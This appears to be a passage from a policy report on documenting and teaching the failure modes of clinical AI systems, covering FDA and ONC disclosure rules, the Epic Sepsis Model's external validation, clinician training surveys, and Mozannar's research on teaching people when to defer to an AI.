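Stopping conditions specify when an agent must hand the task back to a person. The rivaroxaban agent might have to stop when a weight has no unit or when two sources disagree about a dose. A physician who knows this may take a run without a stop as a sign that the sources agreed. She would be justified only if the agent stops reliably, so the document should give a test result as well as the rule. If testers planted 50 conflicting doses and the agent stopped for 45, she would know that it can miss a conflict.

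The document should also explain what the agent's log contains, where clinicians can find it and how long the hospital keeps it. CHAI's card covers how a system interacts with other software and whether it requires human oversight, but has no separate fields for permitted actions, stopping conditions or action logs.

A vendor often cannot complete such a document alone, because hospitals may set an agent's permissions and connect it to their own records. The hospital would have to fill in those parts and keep them current. CHAI recommends revising the card when a developer changes the underlying model or discovers a new risk. For an agent, a new permission or data connection should also prompt a revision. Much of the information may be unavailable at first, since Fan and colleagues found that researchers assess tool selection, error recovery and clinician oversight less consistently than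 task accuracy.

### Whether clinicians read and use the documents

No study appears to have measured how often clinicians open model cards, Model Facts labels or hazard logs in ordinary work, but interviews suggest that they seldom do. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, notes that model cards are not yet widely used and that clinicians lack time and relevant information from manufacturers. Several clinicians in Mingels' interviews doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read about a model, and expected people to skip or forget disclaimers.

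Clinicians who open a document may not understand it. Sendak and colleagues designed the Model Facts label for clinicians, but Mingels cites a study by Frey and colleagues in which participants did not understand the label or its table of performance and validation results.

Evidence on decisions is also limited. *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, a protocol for a randomised study, described earlier findings as mixed on whether transparency supports clinical decisions. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a longer description on 420 American family and internal medicine physicians. The physicians read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and about a fictional AI tool, MedAssist, that recommended for or against treatment.

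Physicians read either five or ten sentences about the tool, assigned at random. Both versions explained how to use the tool and which patient records it drew on. The longer version also described where developers had built and trained the tool, what data they had trained it on, and its AUC. The extra information had no significant effect on physicians' confidence, their view of whether the tool improved care, or their stated decisions. Agreement with "I am confident in this decision" was 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale with the longer description, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

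The experiment suggests that a little more background about a model does not change much. It is weak evidence against failure-mode entries, because neither description contained one. Kim and colleagues also did not measure appropriate reliance, which a good document should improve. A document that made physicians less confident in a wrong answer would be useful, even though the drop in confidence ratings would look like a failure. The physicians answered between May 2023 and January 2024, when only 19% of them had used AI in clinical practice, so the results may be different now.

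Cai and colleagues come closest to testing specific advice. Twenty pathologists studied the introductory slides, then graded prostate biopsies with and without AI over eight weeks and received a short reminder each week. Of the 17 who completed a survey afterwards, nine mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2 when asked what they had found valuable.

| Pathologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
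|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the advice (9) | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention it (8) | 69% | 72% |

The pathologists who mentioned the advice gained seven points from using AI, and the others gained three. The advice may have helped, but more attentive pathologists could both have remembered it better and used the AI better for other reasons. The researchers made the comparison after the study ended, and there was no control group because every pathologist had received the slides.

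The survey also shows how hard it is to get clinicians to remember what a document says. Almost half of the pathologists did not mention its most practical advice, despite the weekly reminders. One found the material hard to absorb before seeing the tool in use, and another thought rereading it after a couple of weeks of use would have been better.

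## Why failure modes often go undocumented

Clinicians can't learn about failures from documents that omit them, and public documents on clinical AI often omit much more basic information. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market. Of these summaries, 59 didn't give the size of the test, 93 didn't report testing at more than one site, and only 17 stated that the developer had considered accuracy in different demographic groups.

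*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024), a larger audit covering the summaries of 692 devices, found similar gaps. About 82% did not give the ages of the patients in the test, and fewer than half gave detailed performance results. If a summary omits ages, a physician who wants to know whether the tool is less accurate in patients over 80 can't find out from it whether the developer tested the tool on anyone that old.

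Neither audit counted failure modes. A detail missing from a public summary may still appear in the device's instructions or in the files the FDA reviewed. The audits also covered only medical devices. Many AI scribes and chart-summarising tools reach clinics without FDA review, so they have no such summary to audit.

Researchers have documented some of the reasons for these gaps. Others are inferences from the way companies build and sell clinical AI.

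### Failures that appear only in local use

A developer can't describe a failure that has never happened in its own tests. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

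Most alerts were false in the test on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them. It missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis. Even the correct alerts were often of little use, because clinicians gave antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of the 843 patients.

The two sets of figures probably differ partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic also objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, though the Michigan team had set the alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. And if every hospital has to tune the model, Epic's published accuracy doesn't describe the version any particular hospital is running.

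Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so the Michigan figures describe an earlier version. But the case shows that a failure can go unrecorded for a long time, even though every hospital that used the model could have compared its alerts with its own sepsis cases.

An agent's failures can depend on even smaller local details. If the vendor of the agent in the spironolactone case had tested it at a hospital that receives discharge letters as searchable text, the agent would have read every letter. The failure would first appear at a hospital that scans its letters.

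### Too many possible failures to list

A sepsis score has a fixed list of inputs, so a developer can at least test what happens when each one is missing. An agent that chooses among eight tools at each of ten steps can follow more than a billion different sequences (8¹⁰), which is too many to test even without accounting for differences between patients.

A vendor can miss a rare failure in testing, just as one physician can miss it in use. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 summaries, a test of 1,000 will probably not reveal it, but hospitals that use the agent for 400,000 summaries a year will get the mistake about 200 times.

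This explanation is an inference from how agents work, and it accounts for incomplete lists of failure modes better than for empty ones. PhysicianBench had only 100 tasks, but they were enough to show that agents often describe an order in the plan without placing it. A vendor could run a similar test on its own product, document the common failures, and state how many cases it tested.

### Knowledge divided among several organisations

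Four organisations may each know part of what caused the spironolactone error.

| Organisation | What it may know | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | The model can write a confident summary from incomplete information. | Which records the product gives the model |
| Vendor of the agent | The agent reads the medication list but not scanned files. | How many of a hospital's letters are scans |
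| Vendor of the record system | The system stores scans separately from searchable text. | Which sources the agent searches |
| Hospital | Letters from the other hospital arrive as scans, and staff are slow to update the medication list. | That the agent skips scans |

Each organisation could document its own part truthfully without anyone warning the physician that the summary may include a drug that another hospital stopped. To write that warning, someone has to combine the information in at least the second and fourth rows. This is easier when one company fills several roles, as Epic does when it supplies both the record system and the agent, and harder when the agent also works in other companies' software.

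The evidence for this cause is indirect. Even within Google's prostate cancer team, different engineers knew about different errors, and separate companies have fewer chances to share what they know. Interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues suggest that each company may expect another to take responsibility.

### Updates that outrun the documents

In the invented example, the hospital tested the chart-summarising agent from 3 to 28 August. If the vendor replaced the underlying model on 1 September, the failure-mode entry would describe an old version just four days after the test ended. Developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about seven weeks after GPT-5.4, although a clinical vendor may wait longer to adopt a new model.

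It is well documented that new AI models are released quickly. Clinical documents probably fall behind these releases, because testing takes time and someone has to pay for it again after each change, but this is an inference. A hospital can reduce the work by keeping the cases that exposed a failure. If it saved the 150 records with a recent scanned letter and each took a minute to check, a member of staff could retest that failure in two and a half hours. They would still need to know that the model had changed, and the retest wouldn't find new failures elsewhere.

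### Errors that nobody reports

In the United States, manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, but individual clinicians don't. These requirements don't cover software that isn't a medical device. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined the reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess the devices' safety and effectiveness.

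Most errors by a scribe or an agent would not qualify as reportable injuries, because a clinician corrects the draft and moves on. These corrections could be one of the best sources of information about failures. If 200 physicians each fix three mistakes a day for 220 working days, they make 132,000 corrections a year. A hospital that reviewed 1% of them might notice, for example, that many involved drugs that had been stopped elsewhere.

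The software may already store the AI's draft and the version the physician signed, but comparing them doesn't show why she changed something. She may have corrected a fact or just preferred a different phrase. Clinicians have to spend time separating corrections from rewording, and the comparison leaves out every error the physician missed.

### Why a company may prefer not to say

Suppose two vendors sell equally accurate summarising agents. One reports that its agent gets the drug list wrong for 36% of patients with a recent scanned letter. The other writes "None" under known risks. A buyer comparing the documents may choose the second vendor, although the first disclosed more.

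Liability can give a vendor reasons both to document a known failure and to omit it. A written record could help an injured patient show that the vendor knew about the failure and sold the product anyway. But a vendor that hides a known danger may be liable for failing to warn. A broad warning that the output may contain errors and that a clinician must review it offers some protection without making the product look worse than its competitors. That could explain why such warnings are so common, but this is an inference, since companies rarely disclose their motives.

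There is firmer evidence that contracts have restricted what users could say. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) reported that some vendors of record systems had used confidentiality clauses that discouraged customers from sharing information about safety problems. Congress responded in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which limits certified developers' ability to block communication about matters such as safety and usability. A hospital can therefore warn others about many of the problems it finds in certified software, though the law does not require it to look for them.

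### What HTI-1 required

Until the end of 2026, one federal rule counters some of these pressures. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary programme that certifies electronic record software. The programme reaches almost all providers because they need certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system in 2024.

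ONC (2024) added disclosure requirements for AI in a rule known as HTI-1. The requirements applied to developers that supplied predictive tools as part of their certified software. These tools use patterns learned from data to produce an output such as a risk score or recommendation.

1. It had to provide 31 source attributes for the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several of them, including the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, its funding and a description of its training and test data. The rule also asked for known risks and limitations, the results of tests on outside data, and plans for monitoring and updates.
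2. It had to make the attributes available to users in plain language. It could show them directly or put them behind a link.
3. It had to let certain users modify the information in the software.
4. It had to assess and manage the risks of each tool. This covered problems such as poor reliability and threats to patient safety.
5. It had to keep the information and its risk management under review.

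Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide the attributes. If the rule had existed when hospitals were buying the Epic Sepsis Model, a purchasing committee could have looked for the model's AUC on outside data. If that field was empty, the committee would have had a reason to run a local test first.

HTI-1 did not, however, require anyone to describe a failure by its trigger, appearance and frequency. A developer could meet the requirement to list known limitations with a general statement. It could also mark some attributes as unavailable, including outside validation, and so comply without ever having commissioned any. The law firm Hooper Lundy explained that ONC set no particular measures or minimum levels of performance.

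Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule* reported that ONC had dropped from the final rule a proposal to make software show when another company's source attributes were missing. If a hospital added an outside company's agent to its record system, a physician might therefore see neither the attributes nor a notice that they were missing.

Tools that hospitals built themselves caused some confusion. Hooper Lundy lists them among the things the HTI-1 rule left out. The certification programme regulates developers of certified software, and a hospital did not become one just by using a readmission model it wrote itself. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to an online guide, advises such a hospital to treat itself as the developer and supply all 31 attributes, which is sensible practice but not a requirement of the rule.

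Even a complete set of attributes would have described an agent poorly, because ONC wrote the list mainly for predictions and included no separate items for permitted actions, stopping conditions or logs. In the spironolactone case, the attributes might have described the agent's data sources accurately without mentioning that it skipped scanned letters.

### How HTI-5 removes the requirements

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven. It received more than 6,400 comments. ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 and published it in the Federal Register two days later. It kept 20 of the criteria it had planned to remove, but it still removed the AI disclosure requirements.

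The National Law Review identifies the provisions that ONC deleted, all from Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The changes to decision support take effect on 28 December 2026.

| Deleted provision | What it covered |
|---|---|
| § 170.315(b)(11)(iv) | Support for source attributes |
| § 170.315(b)(11)(v) | Users' ability to see and modify source attributes |
| § 170.315(b)(11)(vi) | Risk management for predictive tools |
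| § 170.402(b)(4) | The developer's continuing duty to keep the information and risk practices under review |

ONC also removed the source-attribute requirements for evidence-based tools, such as a reminder that follows a published guideline. Certified software must still let clinicians give feedback on those tools. ONC does not require the same for predictive tools, where clinicians' reports could reveal failures the developer had never seen.

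HTI-5 allows disclosure, so developers can leave the existing information in their software, and some may do so because customers want it. But they can also stop updating it, and an outdated description could mislead a physician more than a missing one.

### ONC's reasons

ONC's main practical argument is that the information was of little use in clinics. According to the National Law Review, developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with it. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it first proposed the change. ONC also cited the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation.

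The argument that the disclosures get little use is plausible, since the Dutch clinicians doubted they would find time to read and Kim and colleagues found no significant effect in their experiment. However, the account of low engagement came from developers, who had to pay for the disclosures. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it.

The way developers presented the information may have contributed to its low use. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes HTI-1 as requiring a display for clinicians at the point of care. A link was enough to meet that requirement, but a physician with four minutes per patient has little reason to open a link to a description of training data. Low use under those conditions doesn't show that she would ignore a short warning about scanned letters.

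A pharmacist or purchasing committee could also read the attributes once and write a warning for hundreds of physicians. The number of clinicians who opened the page would not measure that benefit.

ONC's broader aim is to reduce work for developers. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that developers will have more time for providers' specific needs. It also expects more companies to enter the market, giving providers more choice. ONC estimates that the rule will save about $108 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value. This estimate covers every change in the rule, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the AI disclosures.

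For many other requirements, ONC argued that functions already in wide use would remain without a mandate. That argument is less convincing for source attributes, which developers had supplied for only about two years. A hospital might not notice for months that a page of model limitations was out of date, whereas it would notice at once if its record system lost the field for family history.

### Objections to the removal

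The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. California's attorney general also objected to changing them. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that other hospitals and clinicians told ONC they would have to do more of the vetting themselves without standard disclosures.

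The objection about vetting is reasonable because hospitals can easily end up repeating each other's work. If 300 hospitals each spend 40 hours finding out how the same tool was tested, they spend 12,000 hours on questions that the developer could answer once. A large academic centre may have the staff for this, but a small rural hospital may accept the vendor's sales material instead.

Hospitals are unlikely to get lower prices that offset the cost of the extra work. ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of directly reducing customers' costs. Hospitals could still benefit if that investment produces safer software, but they will need to test the software to know whether it is safer.

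The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of record systems, welcomed the final rule in general terms. It said that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and that the association was still studying the details.

The removal makes clinicians less likely to learn about known limitations, but it is unclear how much less likely. Few of them may have been reading the attributes, which did not have to describe specific failures. The people who choose and monitor systems probably lose more. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026, but it has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

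### Documentation duties that remain

Software that the FDA regulates as a medical device must have labelling, which for prescription devices includes relevant hazards, contraindications and precautions. This labelling can alert clinicians to known dangers, but the requirement does not cover the many scribes, summarisers and administrative agents that are not medical devices.

American law also excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, advises developers on how to meet that condition, for example by explaining the software's inputs and logic. The guidance is not binding, but it gives vendors that want to avoid device regulation a reason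 to explain their products.

Such an explanation can help with a single decision. If the agent in the spironolactone case listed its sources, the physician could see that the discharge letter was missing. She still wouldn't know how often the agent overlooks such letters, because the list would cover only the recommendation for this patient.

Federal nondiscrimination law still requires health organisations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the office's disclosure rule as a source of information that could help clinicians comply. After 28 December, hospitals will have the same duty, but certification rules will no longer require developers to tell them whether a tool uses those characteristics.

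The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring descriptions of failure modes. Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use that cover accuracy, limitations and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks to health. For the agent in the spironolactone case, a recent scanned letter could be one of those circumstances. However, the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions and warnings.

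Most American hospitals will come to rely mainly on the purchase contract to obtain information that regulators do not require. Legal 500 advises providers to review their licence and service agreements, since much of what certification used to guarantee will depend on them. A hospital could ask the vendor for its list of known failures, with the number of cases tested, and for notice before each change to the model. It could also ask for the right to test the system and share the results with other hospitals.

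A vendor can't disclose a failure it doesn't know about, such as one that occurs only with one hospital's scanned letters, even if the contract requires disclosure. The hospital has to test for such failures itself, preferably before it signs.

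## What training clinicians receive and how limits can be taught

When a hospital's own tests reveal a failure in an AI system, the hospital still has to explain that failure to the clinicians who check the system's output. Surveys suggest that most of these clinicians have had little training in AI.

### How many clinicians have had training

In the American Medical Association's survey, 73% of American physicians had received some AI training, most often from their employer. Of those with training, only 11% (about 8% of all respondents) said they had received "a lot". Almost all (92%) wanted more.

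The figures are much lower in surveys that ask about formal training. *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* found that 90 of 1,366 health professionals and students in France (6.6%) had received any, and that 78.3% of those who answered a further question wanted it. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* found a similar share, 7.8% of 731 respondents. In *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, 21% of 600 physicians had received specialised training, and another 33.8% had taught themselves. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 survey in Luxembourg, found that all 25 cancer doctors surveyed had used language models, but 22 had no formal training.

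The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap. A physician who had watched a 20-minute video from her employer could count it as "some training" but not as formal training. The percentages don't show how long the training lasted or whether it covered the errors of any product the clinician uses.

Clinicians can feel ready without any training. *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare* surveyed 154 medical students, interns and residents, of whom 94 felt prepared to work with AI. Only 46 had received any training, formal or informal, so at least 48 of those who felt prepared had received none. But in a survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries, 68% reported insufficient training, according to *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026).

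### What the training covers

Clinicians may receive instruction in operating the software. They may also receive AI literacy training, which covers how AI systems work in general and how to judge their output, or system-specific training, which covers the uses, limits and known failures of one product. A course can combine these types of training, but each prepares a physician differently for the agent in the spironolactone case.

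| Training | What she might learn | Whether she would open the scanned letter |
|---|---|---|
| Operating instruction | How to open the summary, edit it and sign the queued orders | Probably not |
| AI literacy training | Language models can write a fluent summary from incomplete information | Perhaps, if she asks herself what could be missing |
| System-specific training | The agent can't read scanned letters, so the drug list is often wrong after a stay at another hospital | Yes, if she remembers the lesson |

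Stanford University's medical school requires all its medical and physician assistant students to take AI literacy training. Its dean, Lloyd Minor, told WBUR that students first learn how language models work, how developers train them and how they differ from an internet search. The school publishes the material on an open website and keeps updating it. Such teaching is still uncommon. WBUR cited a study in which 14% of American medical schools had a curriculum on generative AI in 2024.

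Stanford's approach suits students, who will work in many hospitals with software that doesn't exist yet. But each hospital will still have to teach them which records its own agent skips.

Practising physicians often want training that fits into their work. In the American Medical Association's survey, 49% wanted AI training as part of their training on the record system, 46% wanted it while doing their job, and 39% wanted a live practice environment to experiment in. Only 14% wanted it from AI companies. Adding AI to record-system training would be convenient, but a course that mainly teaches people how to operate the software may leave little time to teach them about the AI's errors.

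### Why limits are often left out

No study appears to have measured why courses leave out a product's limits, but lack of time is one of several plausible causes. In the Elsevier survey, 61% of clinicians said they were seeing more patients, and 56% were struggling to keep up with medical and technological advances. If a hospital can free its staff for only half an hour, it will probably teach them how to operate the software, because they can't use it otherwise.

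Training clinicians on a specific system takes more time when the system is updated often. A hospital that gave 500 physicians a 30-minute lesson after each of four updates a year would use 1,000 hours of their time annually. A general warning that AI makes mistakes takes less time because it doesn't go out of date.

Many hospitals also depend on vendors' training material, which may not mention local failures. The Mayo Clinic asks clinicians who try a new tool to help put the vendor's material into clinical terms, according to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, but a small hospital may lack the staff to do this. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, notes that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and that smaller hospitals are more likely to trust vendors' assurances.

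In his sponsored article in Healthcare Today, the doctor from the scribe company Heidi also argues that careful reading by clinicians is the safety control for scribes, and that almost nobody has been trained to do it. He acknowledges his commercial interest and says suppliers can't solve the problem alone. That may be true, but his argument also shifts some of the responsibility from his company to its customers.

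Clinicians often use tools that their hospital has not chosen. About half the clinicians in the Elsevier survey used AI at work, but only a third of those regularly used tools made for clinical work. The others relied on general tools open to the public. A hospital that forbids such a tool may be reluctant to teach clinicians how it fails, because training could look like approval. Clinicians who use it anyway then have to find its limits themselves.

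Finally, hospitals may measure course attendance or tool use instead of whether clinicians catch errors. Attendance is easy to count, but testing whether clinicians catch errors requires cases with known errors. Mayo checks how well clinicians have adopted a tool after 90 days by looking at repeat use, their comments and their requests for technical help. This can identify people who need more instruction, but a physician who signs every draft without reading it could still appear to be using the tool successfully.

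### Who asks for training

The Joint Commission is the main organisation that accredits American hospitals. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which it published with CHAI in September 2025, recommends that hospitals train clinicians and staff in the proper use and limitations of each AI tool. At a minimum, a hospital should document how users will receive information about the tool and training specific to their role. For example, a nurse who gets a sepsis alert and a physician who decides on antibiotics would need different training. The guidance separately suggests that hospitals consider offering AI literacy education to all staff.

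The guidance is voluntary. CHAI (2025) announced that playbooks would come next, followed by a voluntary Joint Commission certification open to more than 22,000 healthcare organisations. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote about the guidance in December 2025, the Joint Commission did not require it for accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. Palmieri and colleagues still expected the guidance to matter in court, because judges may consult guidance from respected organisations when deciding what counts as reasonable care. A physician sued over an AI error could use it to argue that the hospital was responsible.

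Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers of AI systems, and organisations that use them, to ensure as far as they could that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026). Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that an organisation should document its training but need not certify anyone's competence.

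National authorities have supervised this duty since August 2026. Talent24h's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea* reports that organisations must consider people's knowledge, the context of use and the people the system affects, but that no course is compulsory. In an example from the European Commission, an employer whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should tell them about risks such as hallucinations. A hospital would need to adapt its teaching to clinical work, but it could apparently comply without testing whether staff can spot the system's failures.

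Article 26(2) of the Act sets more specific competence and training requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Patients may want clinicians to have more training in AI than the law requires. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 492 of 524 people said that formal training in AI's limitations and potential errors was "essential" or "very important" for their trust in a doctor's decision. Few people would call such training unimportant when asked directly, so the survey doesn't show how they would rank it against other improvements, such as a longer appointment.

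### What some hospitals do

NYU Langone Health runs a new tool in the background for months before clinicians see its output, while decision support specialists watch how it behaves. The hospital then shows the tool's alerts to a small group of physicians, who judge whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant. Paul Testa, the hospital's chief health informatics officer, told TechTarget that this period also provides information for training.

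Running an AI system in the background, with nobody acting on its output, is a promising way to gather lessons about its limits. If NYU Langone ran the agent from the spironolactone case this way, a pharmacist could compare the drug lists in its summaries with patients' full records and save the incorrect lists as teaching cases, without the errors putting patients at risk. The hospital would have to check for errors deliberately, because tracking how often the agent produced a summary would not reveal them.

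NYU Langone also holds "prompt-a-thons", in which clinicians try new models on blinded patient data. After the health system began showing how much each factor contributed to an alert, clinicians dismissed fewer alerts, which is an improvement only if the alerts they stopped dismissing were correct.

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, clinicians practise in a simulated version of the software that contains no sensitive patient data. When a tool goes live, experienced colleagues are present to help users. Colin Walsh, a physician there, warns that a simulation can't reproduce a clinic, because people in training have an hour set aside and their pagers aren't going off.

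### Teaching with failures and planted errors

Clinicians learn an error boundary more easily from examples of a system's failures than from a statement of its accuracy. In the rivaroxaban case, a trainer could show physicians the report with a kidney clearance of 60, ask what they would check, and then show them the outside laboratory's newer creatinine result, which the system had missed.

A single example can teach the wrong lesson. Some physicians might conclude that the system always gets kidney function wrong, while others might distrust only that laboratory. The trainer should therefore add a similar case in which the system found the latest creatinine result. Physicians can then compare the two cases and see that the date of the result matters, and that a clearance of 60 is not suspicious in itself.

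A simulation with planted errors gives clinicians more practice. Suppose a hospital prepares 24 chart summaries, half of them for patients with a recent scanned letter. The trainer plants a wrong drug or dose in four of those 12, which roughly matches the 36% error rate for such patients in the invented hospital test. A physician decides whether to accept each summary or open the letter, and immediately learns whether she was right. She seldom gets that feedback in the clinic.

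The exercise should include correct summaries and count unnecessary checks, because otherwise she could score perfectly by distrusting every summary. The trainer should also tell her how common the errors are in practice. Four errors in 24 summaries is 17%, whereas the hospital found this error in 4.5% of all summaries. Because of the problem Walsh describes, a good score would show that she can find the error when she has time to look, but not that she will find it during a busy clinic.

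### An algorithm that chooses the lessons

A trainer who picks examples by hand may choose the most memorable failures instead of those that cause the most mistakes. Researchers led by Hussein Mozannar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have developed algorithms to choose the examples.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) assume that people treat a new case as they learned to treat similar ones and otherwise follow their old habits. Their program selects the teaching cases that should reduce errors most if this assumption holds. For each case, the learner gives an answer, receives feedback, sees two contrasting cases, and then writes her own rule for when to rely on the AI.

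In a test of the method, 50 online workers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After nine lessons, only 25 workers had written accurate rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians. The workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 in the test that followed, and the rest scored 53.5. The lessons may have caused this difference, but more able workers could also have been better at both writing rules and answering questions.

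*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a computer to write the rules. In the main experiment, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an AI that marked any light it detected. The method has five steps.

1. **Collect data on people's habits.** The researchers asked 25 people to do the task first without the AI and then with it. For each photograph, the program needs the correct answer, the AI's answer, a person's unaided answer and whether people used the AI's answer.

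2. **Work out where those habits cause errors.** The program compares the errors people make now with the errors they would make under a new rule, which is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. Suppose that in a group of 100 cases, the AI is wrong in 30 and people alone are wrong in 15. If people always accept the AI's answer, a rule to ignore it would prevent 15 errors. If they already ignore it, the rule would prevent none, so the program would not spend a lesson on that group.

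3. **Find groups of similar cases.** Another model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs have similar lists. The program combines this list with the AI's output to form *x* and puts the case in a group if ‖*w* ∘ (*x* − *c*)‖ < *γ*. Here *c* is the centre of the group, *γ* is its radius, and *w* sets how much each number counts. The program looks for the group in which a new rule would prevent the most errors, adds it, and then searches for the next. It also limits the size of each group and favours groups in which the same rule is best for most cases.

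4. **Describe each group in words.** A language model receives descriptions of 15 cases from inside the group and five from outside, and writes a summary that separates them. The program then looks for cases that don't fit, such as a photograph outside the group that matches the summary closely, and the model revises it. One group's first description was of highways at night. After two revisions, it became clear and uncongested highways at night, because the photographs contained no cars.

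5. **Teach the groups.** Learners first read a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on some types of photograph. In each lesson, they answer an example with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description of the group, the recommended rule, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI are on such cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

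The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. Each group of learners had about 50 people.

| Who answered | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on academic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, without lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

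The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, and the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. People who had taken the lessons were also more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, which suggests they had learned something about when to use the AI. They took 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8.

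It is less clear which part of the teaching helped. Another group received examples and feedback based on an older way of grouping the photographs, but no descriptions. That group reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance. The descriptions may have helped, but practice with feedback could account for much of the improvement.

The lessons had no effect on the academic questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people had less to learn because the AI was much more accurate than they were, and because they could sometimes tell from its explanations that its answer was uncertain. A surgeon who asks about an unfamiliar subject may likewise gain little from learning the tool's weak areas, unless it is less accurate than she is in some of them.

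Neither experiment involved clinicians or medical cases, and participants took the test soon after the lessons, so the results don't show whether a physician would remember the rules a month later or apply them with a patient waiting. Both experiments also involved an AI that gives one answer at a time, whereas an agent can go wrong at any of several steps.

### What a hospital would need

To apply the method, a hospital would first need several hundred cases with reliable answers that the developer had not used to train the system. If reading a whole chart takes twenty minutes, as in the spironolactone case, checking 1,200 charts would take 400 hours. A smaller sample would take less time but make the lessons less certain. If the agent was wrong in 10 of 30 cases in a group, its true error rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

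The hospital would also need to measure when its clinicians currently rely on the system and how accurate they are without it. If it can't do both, it should probably measure accuracy first. In simulations from the 2021 study, learners finished about 6 points below the best possible accuracy when the program had full information about them. They finished 7 points below without information on their reliance habits and 13 points below without information on their accuracy.

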